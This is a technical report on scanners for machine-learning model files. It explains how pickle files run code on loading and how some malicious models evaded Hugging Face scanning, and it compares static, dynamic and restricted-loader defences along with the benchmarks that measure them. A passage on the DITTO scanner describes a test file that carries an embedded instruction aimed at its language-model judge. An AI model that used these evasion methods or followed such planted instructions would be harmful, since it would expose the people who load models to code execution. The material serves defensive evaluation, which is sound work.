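# Choosing, testing and updating scanners for machine-learning model files

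## Why model files can carry attacks

A machine-learning model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Training costs a lot, so people share finished models on public websites called model hubs, where others download them to run as they are or to train further on their own data. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,107,935 model repositories on the largest hub, run by the company Hugging Face. Loading a model usually takes a line or two of Python. With some kinds of file, loading also runs any program the uploader put inside, with the same access to files, passwords and the network as the person loading it. A scanner examines a model file and reports whether it looks malicious, ideally before anyone loads it.

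A model artifact, the file or folder that holds a trained model, can contain a description of the model's structure, configuration settings and sometimes ordinary Python code, as well as weights. The code has a legitimate purpose. A research team that invents a new kind of layer cannot describe it in a settings file, so it ships the Python that defines it. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of the Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The widely used *transformers* library runs this code during loading only if the user turns on an option to trust it. Siddiq and colleagues also ran three model-file scanners and a general antivirus program over the repositories they had collected. The tools reported nothing in the Python that loading would execute, which is unsurprising because they mainly inspect saved model files. A clean result for the weights is therefore no evidence that the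 scripts in the same folder are safe.

Reviewers can read those scripts, but a weights file is harder to inspect, and in one very common format it is a program.

### The pickle machine

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the main framework for building models, uses it by default. The documentation for Python's *pickle* warns that the module "is not secure" and that nobody should load pickle data from an untrusted source. This is because a pickle file stores an object as a sequence of small instructions rather than a list of values, and the loader (the library function that opens the file) runs those instructions in order to rebuild the object.

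The loader runs them on a stack machine, which keeps a pile of values. Each instruction puts something on top of the pile, or takes a few things off the top and puts a result back. At the stop instruction, whatever lies on top becomes the loaded object. Most instructions do dull work such as adding a number or gathering some values into a list. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, sort the ones that matter for security into three groups:

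- Import instructions fetch a named function or class from the Python installation on the user's machine.
- Invoke instructions take a function and its arguments off the pile, call the function and leave the result.
- Alter instructions change an object that already exists, for instance by adding an entry to a dictionary.

Pickle saves only a function's name and module, not its code, and the loader imports the module if necessary. An attacker therefore cannot ship a function of their own, but this protects very little. Every Python installation includes functions that run operating-system commands and others that run text as Python code, and a pickle file can name any of them.

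Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* documentation compares a harmless file with a malicious one. The harmless file stores one sentence using five instructions, which give the format version, give the length of what follows, put the sentence on the stack, save it for reuse, and stop. None of them imports or calls anything. The malicious file also stores a sentence, but a few extra instructions come before it. They import the built-in function that runs text as code, put a line of Python on the stack as its argument, and call the function. The sentence then loads as usual. The user gets the expected data and, in this demonstration, a taunting message on the screen. A real attacker could do anything the user's account has permission to do.

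The pickle loader runs each instruction as it reads it, without first checking that the whole file is valid, so the first half of a file that breaks off halfway will still run. This mattered in early 2025, when the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face. Its researcher Zanki told CyberScoop, in *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, that the hub's scanning tool validated a pickle before examining it, whereas the loader starts executing it straight away.

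Ordinary models also import a function and call it, so that sequence alone is not a sign of attack. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy library whose array class registers a weight-reading function with pickle. The saved file then contains the names of that function and of the file that holds the weights. On loading, the machine imports the function and calls it. The instructions are the same types as in the malicious example, and only the function and its argument differ.

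Instructions that alter objects cause a subtler problem, because they can reach objects outside the model. One type of import instruction finds its target through a lookup table that Python keeps, instead of naming the target directly. Qin and colleagues showed that a pickle can change this table and then import through it, so the dangerous function never appears as the named target of any import. To work out what such a file does, a scanner has to track the pickle machine's state from one instruction to the next.

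### Formats that hold data and formats that hold instructions

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) calls pickle a code-based format because it saves code objects directly, and contrasts it with data-based formats, which only describe a model. Safetensors, from Hugging Face, is a very simple data-based format. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file consists of a JSON text header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the arrays, followed by the raw numbers. The file contains nothing to execute, and safetensors is now the default format on the Hugging Face hub.

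A file that contains only weights cannot rebuild a model by itself. The model's structure must come from elsewhere, usually a well-known library that already includes it. If no library does, the user must fetch the model's code separately, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that the user then has to trust that code instead. People still use pickle partly because it avoids this inconvenience by saving nearly any Python object whole.

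In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) rated pickle and four close relatives as fully open to code injection, four TensorFlow and Keras formats as partly open, and six other formats as free of known problems. These ratings are still useful for a first sorting, but two later findings show how misleading a format's name can be.

The six included NumPy's array files, some of which need pickle to load, so Qin and colleagues put both NumPy extensions on their list of files to check. More seriously, Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, two libraries that save a model's structure as JSON. JSON cannot execute anything, but a loader that reads a function's name from the JSON, fetches that function and calls it acts something like a pickle machine with a different input language. Whether a file is safe to open therefore depends on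 both its format and the loader that reads it.

A stricter loader can also make a pickle file much safer. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) explains that the standard loading function has used a restricted mode by default since version 2.6. This mode runs only the functions and classes on an allowlist of imports treated as safe, and raises an error at anything else. PyTorch warns that the mode does not stop a file from exhausting the machine's resources, and that memory corruption might still be possible.

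The larger problem is that the restricted mode also rejects harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and in 219 of them (15.4%) at least one model needed an import that the mode forbids. Some libraries therefore switch the mode off. One of them is the language-processing library flair, which had a model that had been downloaded more than a million times. People who load such models have to rely on a scanner or inspect the file themselves.

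### Between the file name and the pickle

A pickle is usually stored inside an archive or compressed file, and the sequence of steps that unpacks it is called the loading path. A PyTorch .pt file is normally a ZIP archive containing a small pickle that describes the model, a folder with the weights, and a version marker. The loader opens the archive, finds the pickle, runs it and fills the arrays from the folder. PyTorch can also read an older layout based on TAR, another archive format. The joblib library decompresses files in several formats before it reads the pickle, and NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit packs a pickle-based checkpoint into a TAR archive.

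A file's extension is a poor guide to whether it needs pickle to load. Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 files whose extensions suggested pickle but for which Hugging Face offered no valid scan result. Of these, 685 needed pickle to load, 580 did not, and one was inaccessible. Files without valid scan results are not a typical sample, but guessing from the extension would have been wrong for almost half of these 1,266.

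A scanner that uses its own unpacking code has to extract the same pickle as the loader. If it cannot decompress the file, or looks in a different place inside the archive, it never reads the instructions that will run. The two malicious models that ReversingLabs reported seem to have escaped detection this way, because they were PyTorch files in an unusual compression format. A result of "nothing found" can therefore mean either that the scanner read the pickle and saw no problem or that it never read the pickle.

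### How common pickle files are now

In the most recent count, Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (9.3%). The repositories were created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026, and each had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The researchers first listed the 10,125 files with one of thirteen extensions that may conceal a pickle. They counted 8,859 of these as pickles because Hugging Face's own pickle scan had returned a result for them. They tested the rest themselves, for example by loading PyTorch files in an isolated container. NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI had all published some of the pickle-based files, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

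An earlier study by Kellas and colleagues gave a far higher figure, finding pickle files in 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Some of the gap probably reflects a real move to safetensors, but the studies also used different methods. Kellas and colleagues included repositories of every age and judged formats by file extension, while Qin and colleagues looked only at new repositories and checked the doubtful files. Old models stay in use for years, and publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle copy beside it. An organisation that mostly downloads established models should therefore expect to find pickle files more than 9.3% of the time.

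Neither figure is a count of attacks. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand the 685 files without a scan result and the 21 that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and found nothing malicious.

### Counting a scanner's mistakes

To measure a scanner's accuracy, a tester runs it on files already known to be malicious or safe, then sorts the verdicts into four groups: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

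| | Scanner flags the file | Scanner passes the file |
|---|---|---|
| **File is malicious** | True positive | False negative |
| **File is harmless** | False positive | True negative |

The false-negative rate is the share of malicious files that the scanner passes as clean. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags. Many studies also report a single score, F1, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of malicious files flagged, FP is the number of harmless files flagged, and FN is the number of malicious files passed as clean. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means no mistakes.

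F1 depends on the mix of files in the test. Suppose a scanner catches all of 100 malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. With 1,000 harmless files in the test, it raises 10 false alarms and F1 is 0.95. With 100,000, it raises 1,000 false alarms and F1 falls to 0.17, although the scanner has not changed. Malicious files are rare on real hubs, so the second mix is closer to daily use. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the mix in this way, so they are better figures for comparing scanners.

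A scanner may also crash or fail to unpack a file, and these outcomes fit none of the four cells. Qin and colleagues account for them separately with scanning coverage, the share of files for which the scanner finishes and gives a verdict. They calculate both error rates only on those files, so a tool can show low error rates partly because it skipped the difficult ones. In *Beyond F1* (2026), a benchmark of three scanners, one scanner left its analysis incomplete for 78 of 145 groups of test files. The benchmark also included ten groups of malformed files that were not known to be safe or malicious, so even a finished scan of them cannot count as right or wrong.

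A label such as "unsafe" can mean that a file can run code of the uploader's choosing or that it does harm, and many disputes over scanner accuracy come from mixing the two. For example, most of the 21 files that Hugging Face marked "unsafe" were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, and they import a built-in function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can use that function too, but in these files it only helps to rebuild the part of the model that detects objects. Qin and colleagues count all 21 warnings as false positives because they judge files by harm, but someone judging by capability could call the warnings correct. Digregorio and colleagues found the same problem with Keras, where scanners on the hub flagged harmless models merely because they contained a Lambda layer, which can hold Python code.

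The confusion also affects the count of missed attacks. Researchers usually build test attacks that do no damage, such as a file that runs a system command to print a word. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues propose, has a language model judge what a pickle's imports are for. When they switched it to a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, it judged 24 of the benchmark's malicious files safe, and these turned out to be obvious demonstrations of this type. The verdicts are defensible if files are judged by the harm they do. The benchmark scored them as false negatives, and a security team would probably agree, since the same file with a different command would be a working attack.

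What a scanner should check depends on how its result will be used. A company that can require safetensors needs to know only whether a file can run code, and it loses little by rejecting a harmless pickle. If a company's engineers depend on models that exist only as pickle, warnings that a file can run code will appear on many of the files they want, and someone will then have to find out why each import is there.

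## How scanners reach a verdict

Hugging Face labeled harmless YOLO models "unsafe" because they use getattr, a built-in lookup function. Other harmless files need it too. Qin and colleagues found a model that uses it to pick a training option from a fixed set. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that the *transformers* library routinely saves a file of training settings that needs getattr, so such files are very common. But an attacker can also use getattr to reach a dangerous function through an innocent-looking object.

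The import alone therefore does not show whether a file is malicious. That depends on which object the file passes to getattr, which attribute name it looks up, and what it does with the result. Scanner designs differ mainly in how much of this they analyze.

### Lists of imports

The simplest scanners compare the imports in a file with a list. ModelScan, an open-source tool from the security company Protect AI, uses a denylist. According to its page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the tool reads a file byte by byte as if it were text, searches for unsafe code signatures, and ranks what it finds by severity, from low to critical. It never loads the model, so the scan cannot set off an attack. The signatures are names of imported functions in a pickle and names of operations in a TensorFlow model, such as the ones that read and write files on disk.

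ModelScan's denylist includes getattr, so the tool flags the YOLO models regardless of how they use it. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran ModelScan on 252 harmless files and traced all 16 of its false alarms to this entry.

A denylist misses any dangerous function that nobody has added to it. Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, went through the first 20 pages of a single PyPI search in October 2025 and found more than 20 modules that could give an attacker a remote shell, many of which were on no scanner's denylist. This count somewhat overstates the danger, because a pickle can only import packages that the victim has already installed. Python's standard library and the common machine-learning libraries matter more, since nearly everyone who loads models has them. A denylist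 also fails when a harmless-looking file fetches its harmful part from elsewhere during loading, because the scanner can't read code that isn't in the file. Kellas and colleagues found malicious models of this type that ModelScan had passed.

ModelScan returns different exit codes for a clean result, a failed scan and a scan that found no supported files. A script that checks only for the "vulnerabilities found" code will treat all three as clean.

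Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist instead. It translates the pickle into an equivalent Python program, without running it, and then checks the imports. Qin and colleagues report that the default list permits only a few built-in types, such as sets and true/false values. Nearly every real model also imports something from PyTorch or another library, so Fickling flagged almost all the harmless files in their benchmark. In one example from Nambiar and colleagues, it marked a harmless model unsafe for importing PyTorch's own class for arrays of numbers. It also flags getattr, but users learn very little from a warning that appears on practically every model.

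In return, an allowlist this short limits attackers to permitted imports or files that Fickling cannot parse. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes broader, hand-written allowlists for trusted machine-learning libraries, and a mode that attaches Fickling's checks to Python's pickle loader. Fickling's translation of pickles into Python may be more useful than its verdict. Ohayon and colleagues used it to read pickles as code when they labelled 727 files by hand. For a large model, though, the few lines that matter can be hard to find among thousands of routine ones.

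PickleScan, built by Matthieu Maitre, marks imports on its denylist as dangerous and imports on its allowlist as safe, and gives everything else a middle rating. Hugging Face uses PickleScan on the files it hosts. Of the 8,859 files in Qin and colleagues' count that had a scan result, 5,840 were labelled "safe". Another 2,998, about a third, got the middle label, "caution", which leaves the decision to the user.

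Both harmless and malicious files can get this middle label. Nambiar and colleagues describe two models that Hugging Face's version of the scanner marked as needing attention: the harmless model with the PyTorch array class, and a malicious one that ran a system command through an obscure package. The standalone PickleScan passed both. Ignoring the middle label means missing the malicious model, while rejecting every file that has it means losing the harmless one. Researchers face the same choice when they convert PickleScan's output to a yes or no, so they can get very different error rates for the same tool.

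Checking a flagged file properly takes time, and few users will do it for each download. When Hugging Face warned about imports in a popular language model from the flair library, Kellas and colleagues found the model harmless by going through its operations and then reading flair's source code to confirm that the operations belonged there.

PickleScan puts getattr on its dangerous list, so YOLO models, which import it, get the most serious label. The alert names the import but does not show what the file does with it. Ali and Case counted the same 16 false alarms for PickleScan as for ModelScan.

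### Rules for many formats

ModelAudit extends static scanning to many kinds of model artifact. Besides checking for dangerous imports, it has rules that look for signs of a known vulnerability or for library versions that have one. These rules catch attacks that a list of pickle imports would not cover, but a harmless file can show the same signs.

Ali and Case explain how this produced ModelAudit's false alarms in their test. One rule for a published vulnerability matched ordinary dictionaries of weights. Another flagged parameter names in TorchScript, a PyTorch format for saved programs, as dangerous built-in functions. In TensorFlow models, the tool flagged the operations that save and restore weights, which harmless models also contain. Ali and Case do not list getattr as a cause. The false alarms seem to come less from any single import than from the tool's many rules, each of which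 can flag a harmless file.

A scanner's coverage also depends on which optional packages are installed. The package's PyPI entry, *Static scanning library for detecting malicious code, backdoors, and other security risks*, describes a diagnostic command that lists the scanners that are unavailable because of missing packages. ModelScan similarly needs optional extras to scan TensorFlow and H5 files. The same version of a scanner can therefore produce different results for the same file on two machines.

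### Counting instructions

SafePickle, the scanner that Ohayon and colleagues propose, ignores the names of imports altogether. It counts how often each type of pickle instruction appears and divides by the total:

f(i) = n(i) / N

Here n(i) is the number of instructions of type i in the file, and N is the total number of instructions. Pickle has 68 instruction types, so a file becomes a list of at most 68 shares that add up to 1. Hugging Face's example of a harmless pickle has five different instructions, so each has a share of 0.2 and every other type has a share of zero.

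A classifier then learns which patterns of shares are typical of malicious files. Ohayon and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on labelled examples from a collection of 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, performed best. They also tried three methods that learn only from harmless files and flag anything unusual, but these did worse.

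This design has no list to maintain, and it can catch an attack that uses a function nobody has thought of if the surrounding instructions look unusual. However, it cannot distinguish one import from another. The classifier treats a file that imports getattr the same as one that imports a function for running system commands if both contain the same number of each instruction. SafePickle therefore has no rule that flags a YOLO model for using getattr, but it also cannot check whether the use is harmless.

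The shares are also a problem because they depend on file size. Many malicious files are tiny, so an import and a call make up much of the file. In a model with thousands of instructions, one additional call hardly changes the shares. Ohayon and colleagues say that resistance to deliberately altered instruction counts still needs to be evaluated.

A trained classifier also depends on the examples it learned from. The random forest passed 97% of harmless files from its own collection but only 61% of those Kellas and colleagues had collected. It returns a label without a reason, so someone who gets a false alarm has no suspicious import to look up.

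### Emulating the pickle machine

DITTO, from Qin and colleagues, is the only static scanner described here whose verdict depends on how a file uses getattr. It works in four steps.

1. DITTO asks the normal loader, such as PyTorch's, to open the file. The loader unpacks it as usual, and DITTO takes over just before the pickle would run. This avoids the errors that other scanners make when they unpack files with their own code.
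2. It emulates the pickle machine. Routine instructions work normally, but DITTO does not carry out the sensitive ones that import, call or alter something outside an allowlist. It puts a placeholder on the stack, with a record of the operation and its inputs. If a later instruction uses the placeholder, the new record points back to the old one.
3. It starts from each sensitive operation and follows these records backwards, keeping everything the operation depends on and dropping the rest. On average this cut the trace from 2,995 states to 404.
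4. It sends the remaining trace to a language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the instruction that a harmless model should only call functions that load its structure and weights. The language model describes how the file uses each import and then rates the file as likely benign or likely malicious.

The allowlist in the second step comes from PyTorch's restricted weights-only mode. DITTO uses it only to choose which imports to examine more closely, and an import missing from the list does not count against the file.

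For YOLO11, a harmless model, the trace shows getattr fetching the method that runs the detection module, with no file, network or process activity afterwards. The language model rated the file benign, but ModelScan, Fickling and PickleScan all flagged it. In a malicious model that Qin and colleagues describe, DITTO reduced 258 states to two. Those two showed the file importing a function that runs text as code, then calling it on text the attacker had supplied. Both verdicts depend on the arguments and on what happens next, which a list of names doesn't include.

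The third step matters for accuracy as well as cost. When Qin and colleagues skipped it and sent complete traces, false alarms on their benchmark rose from 7 to 50.

The language model is also the weakest part of the design. Over three runs DITTO produced 20 false alarms, and Qin and colleagues read all of them. In 7, the language model described harmless behaviour but rated the file malicious. In the other 13, the trace contained too little information to show that the file was harmless. A missed attack would be worse, and an attacker could try to cause one because they control some of the text that the language model reads. Qin and colleagues tested one file with an embedded instruction to ignore warnings. DITTO still caught it, but one test is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

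DITTO's placeholders also limit it, because they don't provide what the real functions would have returned. If the harmful part would be fetched from elsewhere during loading, the language model has to recognise the danger from the request alone. DITTO also needs the right loader, but unless the user names one, it guesses from the file extension, which is often misleading. The default setup sends the trace to an outside company's server, which may rule out that setup for confidential models.

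### Running the model and watching

A dynamic scan loads a pickle in an isolated machine instead of predicting what it will do. The scanner usually records system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file, starting another program or connecting to a network. This record doesn't show the pickle using getattr to look up part of an object, because the lookup happens inside the Python process and needs no system call. If an attacker uses the lookup to reach a function that starts a shell, however, the record does show the shell starting.

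Ordinary loading also produces thousands of system calls, which makes malicious ones hard to pick out. An early tool, ModelTracer, raises an alert when a model makes a system call that starts a program, opens a network socket, connects a socket, or changes a file's permissions. This is a denylist of system calls instead of imports, and it has the same weaknesses. Kellas and colleagues point out that it misses attacks that only read or write files. Nambiar and colleagues show that it flagged a harmless model because loading the model opened a socket, even though the socket was bound to the machine's own address.

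Nambiar and colleagues built DynaHug to learn how models normally behave when loaded. They take popular PyTorch models with the same Hugging Face task label, such as text generation, load each one in a container and log its system calls. They use the type and frequency of these calls to train a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around examples of a single kind. DynaHug flags new models that fall outside the boundary. They reasonably assume, but do not check, that the training models are harmless because many users have liked them.

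DynaHug inevitably flags harmless models that are unlike its training examples. When Ali and Case ran a version trained on text-generation models over a collection with many other kinds, including YOLO, it flagged every file. It flagged the YOLO models because they were image models, not because of getattr. An organisation would need a separate classifier for each task, as Nambiar and colleagues intended. DynaHug also monitors only the loading phase, so it misses attacks that start when someone first uses the model.

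ModelShield, by Ali and Case, tries to separate the system calls a model causes from background activity. It wraps the functions that load and run models in 17 machine-learning frameworks. When one of these functions starts, the wrapper stores an identifier and the current phase, loading or use, in memory that the operating system's kernel can read. Small monitoring programs in the kernel attach the identifier to each system call from that thread, and pass it on when the thread starts another thread or process. ModelShield also generates an artificial input of a suitable type, such as a random image, and runs the model on it.

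The scanner compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns in eight classes. The largest class, theft of sensitive information, has 83 patterns. Each pattern is an ordered series of steps. One pattern for stolen credentials consists of opening a private key file, reading it, connecting to an outside address, and sending data over that connection. The steps must also be related. The model must read the file it opened, and the amount it sends must be plausible for the amount it read, allowing for encodings that make data longer. Without these conditions, the scanner could wrongly flag a model that read one system file and separately downloaded its weights.

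ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files in the same test, which included YOLO models. It cannot detect an attack that does nothing during the scan, for example because the code needs a package that the scanning machine lacks, targets Windows when the scanner runs Linux, or waits for a particular input or date. It also deliberately ignores a model that reads a sensitive file but takes no further harmful step. Although ModelShield watches behaviour, it still relies on a list of patterns that people have to extend. Ali and Case used GPT-5.5 to review the records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed. The review found one malicious model, which led to one new pattern, but also produced false alarms that the researchers had to rule out by hand.

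RE-MOAT, which Digregorio and colleagues built for their 2026 paper on dynamic analysis, uses an allowlist of expected behaviour instead of patterns of attack. The allowlist defines which interactions with the computer are normal while a model loads, makes predictions or trains, and RE-MOAT reports anything else. It should therefore catch new kinds of attack without needing a new pattern. This works only if harmless models behave predictably in each phase. Digregorio and colleagues argue that they do, because most of the behaviour depends on the framework and not the individual model.

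### Restricted loaders

All these tools assess a file and leave the user to decide whether to load it. A restricted loader instead refuses anything outside its allowlist, so the user gets either a working model or an error.

PyTorch's weights-only mode uses the same list of allowed names for every model. Qin and colleagues document that in PyTorch 2.13.0 the list contains a few basic Python types, number and array types, and the functions that rebuild arrays. It includes neither getattr nor any of YOLO's own classes. When Kellas and colleagues tried the mode on their 252 harmless models, it blocked 95 (37.7%). It blocked every model from flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two generations of YOLO, and loaded every model from the other twelve libraries. Users can add names to the list, but they have to work out for themselves which additions are safe.

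PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, generates separate lists for each library. It reads the library's source code, beginning with the class that represents the finished model. If a class specifies a function for rebuilding itself, PickleBall permits that function. Otherwise it permits the class and moves on to its subclasses and the types of its attributes, until it finds no new classes. One list covers what a file may import, and a shorter one covers the functions the file may call. For the newer YOLO library, the lists have 1,816 and 61 entries.

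PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module during loading. If a file imports something that isn't on PickleBall's list of allowed imports, PickleBall inserts a dummy object and continues loading. The dummy raises an error only if the model later tries to use it. This helps because many models carry leftover training information that they don't need for predictions. For flair, the list lacked 17 of the imports in the models, but 17 of the 18 models still worked.

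Kellas and colleagues counted a harmless model as a success if it loaded and gave the same result on a test input as with the normal loader. PickleBall succeeded on 201 models and failed on 51 (20.2%), although it blocked every malicious file. Of the failures, 44 were YOLO models, four came from PyAnnote, two from the speech library MeloTTS and one from flair. Among the failures outside YOLO, some models used information that the library had attached after creating the object, one depended on a class kept only for compatibility with old files, and the MeloTTS models opened a second pickle while making a prediction.

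Qin and colleagues attribute the YOLO failures to customised or potentially harmful imports such as getattr, but Kellas and colleagues blame inconsistent naming, because the models refer to some components by their full names and to others by shortened names that are not on the list. Kellas and colleagues ran the loader and investigated the failures, so their explanation deserves more weight, though a single file could have both problems.

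Permitting getattr would not be a good fix, because a loader that decides by name would then permit it for attackers too. Kellas and colleagues also note that well-built restricted loaders rule out chains of attribute lookups by design. Restricted loaders have the same trouble with context as ModelScan, and they deal with it by refusing to load the file, so an error from one is weak evidence that the file is malicious.

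Blocking also leaves some risk. An attacker might combine permitted functions into something harmful, though neither Kellas and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues knew of such an attack on PyTorch's list. Ohayon and colleagues object that PickleBall trusts the library's source code, so if someone has tampered with the library, the generated list may permit the attacker's function. The lists also need updating when a library changes. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of 5 of their 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse it.

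### Maintainers, versions and formats

Companies or individual developers maintain the scanners that rely on lists and rules, and PyTorch maintains its own restricted loader. The other tools come from research groups. The versions given below for Fickling, PickleScan and ModelAudit are the ones Ali and Case tested in 2026.

| Tool | Maintainer | Version or availability | Formats |
|---|---|---|---|
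| ModelScan | Protect AI, now owned by Palo Alto Networks | 0.8.8 | Pickle and related formats, PyTorch, TensorFlow SavedModel, Keras |
| Fickling | Trail of Bits | 0.1.11 | Pickle |
| PickleScan | Matthieu Maitre | 1.0.4 | Pickle-based files |
| ModelAudit | Probably Promptfoo | 0.2.45 | Many, including pickle, PyTorch, NumPy and TensorFlow |
| SafePickle | Ohayon and colleagues | Data public, code not released | Pickle |
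| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | Research code on GitHub | Pickle-based files, through six loaders |
| DynaHug | Nambiar and colleagues | Research prototype | PyTorch pickle files |
| ModelShield | Ali and Case | Research code on GitHub | 36 formats from 17 frameworks |
| Weights-only mode | PyTorch | Included in PyTorch | PyTorch files |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | Research code on GitHub | Pickle, with a list for each library |

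According to the *ModelScan* product page, Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, has bought Protect AI, which maintains the tool. Protect AI also sells a commercial scanner, Guardian, which it advertises as having newer scanners and supporting more formats than the free tool. Ali and Case credit ModelAudit to the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, but the telemetry settings on the package's PyPI page include the name of Promptfoo, a maker of testing tools for AI applications.

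A scanner's test results can depend on its version. Ohayon and colleagues tested PickleScan 0.0.30, and Ali and Case tested 1.0.4, so the two papers may be describing quite different lists. An organisation can also install an old version by accident. ModelAudit, for example, needs Python 3.10 or later, and on an older Python the usual install command may fetch an earlier release.

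## Tests on samples built for the purpose

To measure how often a scanner is wrong, a tester needs files already known to be malicious or safe, and the easiest way to get them is to make them. *Evaluating Bug Finders* (Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues, 2015), which covers tools that look for bugs in source code, lists three things a test set should have: enough cases for meaningful statistics, certain knowledge of which cases are bad, and a resemblance to what the tool will meet in real use. It concludes that any two are obtainable but that nobody has a test set with all three. Files made in bulk for a test have the first two but not the third.

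Antivirus testers have argued for decades about whether to make their own malware. *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016), from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, sets out both sides. Supporters argue that a newly made sample is the only kind that a vendor certainly has not seen. Opponents argue that it may look nothing like what attackers make, and that testers don't need it because people were already finding more than 45,000 new samples of real malware a day in 2009. This last objection is weak for model files. Qin and colleagues collected only 92 malicious models for their benchmark, including researchers' demonstrations, so anyone who wants several hundred will have to make most of them.

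### The eBay benchmark

The best-documented test of this kind is *Beyond F1*, by Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay, which makes none of the scanners tested. They ran ModelScan 0.8.6, ModelAudit 0.2.52 and Fickling 0.1.12 offline on each of 170 files they had generated with scripts: 130 pickles, 30 PyTorch checkpoints (saved model files) and 10 containers with a pickle inside. The time limit per file was 60 seconds for ModelScan, 10 for ModelAudit and 5 for Fickling.

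The files form 145 families, each consisting of one original file and any altered copies of it. Seventy families are malicious, of which 60 run code during loading and 10 are polyglots, files that are valid in more than one format at once. Another 65 are harmless, of which 50 are control files and 15 are checkpoints. The remaining ten are malformed and have no label, so a scanner can be judged right or wrong only on the other 135.

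Each run ended in one of six outcomes:

- Detected: the scan finished and reported the danger under test.
- Clean: the scan finished and reported no such danger.
- Not applicable: the scanner does not claim to handle this kind of file.
- Incomplete: the scan produced no definite verdict.
- Scanner error: the scanner failed to run, or its output was unreadable.
- Non-security finding: the scanner reported something else, such as a structural defect or a licensing problem.

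Lan and colleagues sorted the runs by reading the scanners' messages as well as their exit codes, because some tools return a nonzero code after a successful detection, which a simple script would treat as a crash.

### A perfect score on half the files

Only "detected" and "clean" are verdicts that can be right or wrong, and the usual accuracy measures use nothing else. With TP, FP, TN and FN for true and false positives and negatives:

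Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of warnings that are correct. Recall is the share of malicious families that the scanner flagged, out of those it judged. This F1 is the same quantity as the earlier formula, rearranged. None of the three counts an unfinished scan, so Lan and colleagues added a fourth measure:

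Labelled-family decision rate = (TP + FP + TN + FN) / 135

| | ModelScan | ModelAudit | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious families flagged (of 70) | 22 | 70 | 60 |
| Harmless families flagged (of 65) | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Harmless families passed (of 65) | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Labelled families without a verdict (of 135) | 68 | 0 | 25 |
| Precision | 100% | 54% | 55% |
| Recall on judged families | 100% | 100% | 100% |
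| F1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Labelled-family decision rate | 49.6% | 100% | 81.5% |

ModelScan has a perfect F1 because it made no mistakes on the 67 families it classified. But it caught only 22 of the 70 malicious families, or 31%, because it failed to finish on the other 48. If those 48 counted as misses, its F1 would be 2 × 22 / (2 × 22 + 48), or 0.48.

The fairer figure for ModelScan depends on what the organisation does with files that get no verdict. If it blocks them, it keeps out every malicious family but also blocks 20 harmless ones. If a script passes any file that raises no warning, 48 malicious families get in.

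Lan and colleagues do not explain why so many scans failed to finish. The 60-second limit can't be the main cause, since 95% of ModelScan's runs ended within 16.3 seconds. Scans also fail to finish on real files. Qin and colleagues ran ModelScan on the 685 pickle-based files from Hugging Face that had no scan result there, and it finished only 69.5% of them.

ModelAudit and Fickling have the opposite problem, flagging too many harmless files. Delaitre and colleagues point out that when a test contains about as many bad cases as good ones, a tool that flags everything still gets a precision of about 50%. On the eBay files, flagging every labelled family would give a precision of 52%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.68. ModelAudit's F1 of 0.70 is barely better. Fickling flagged all 110 labelled families it judged, so its warnings did not separate malicious files from harmless ones in this collection.

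As a remedy, Delaitre and colleagues describe pairing each bad case with a repaired twin and crediting the tool only if it flags the bad case and not the repaired one. Lan and colleagues did not pair their files, but Fickling would have scored zero on such a measure because it cleared none of the harmless ones.

The harmless files that ModelAudit and Fickling flagged all rebuild custom objects. Lan and colleagues judged files by harm rather than capability, so they counted these warnings as errors, though they accept that some companies would want such warnings. The 92% (60 of 65) is a poor estimate of how often ModelAudit would flag ordinary models, because most of the harmless families are custom objects of the sort that triggers its warnings.

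### Why copies count once

Of the 145 families, five have five files each, five have two, and the rest have one. Some of the copies are identical to the original except for the name. A scanner that catches the original will almost certainly catch the copies, so counting each file would record the same observation several times. For example, if a test has one malicious family with five files and nine with one file each, a scanner that catches only the first family has a detection rate of 36% (5 of 14) by file but 10% (1 of 10) by family.

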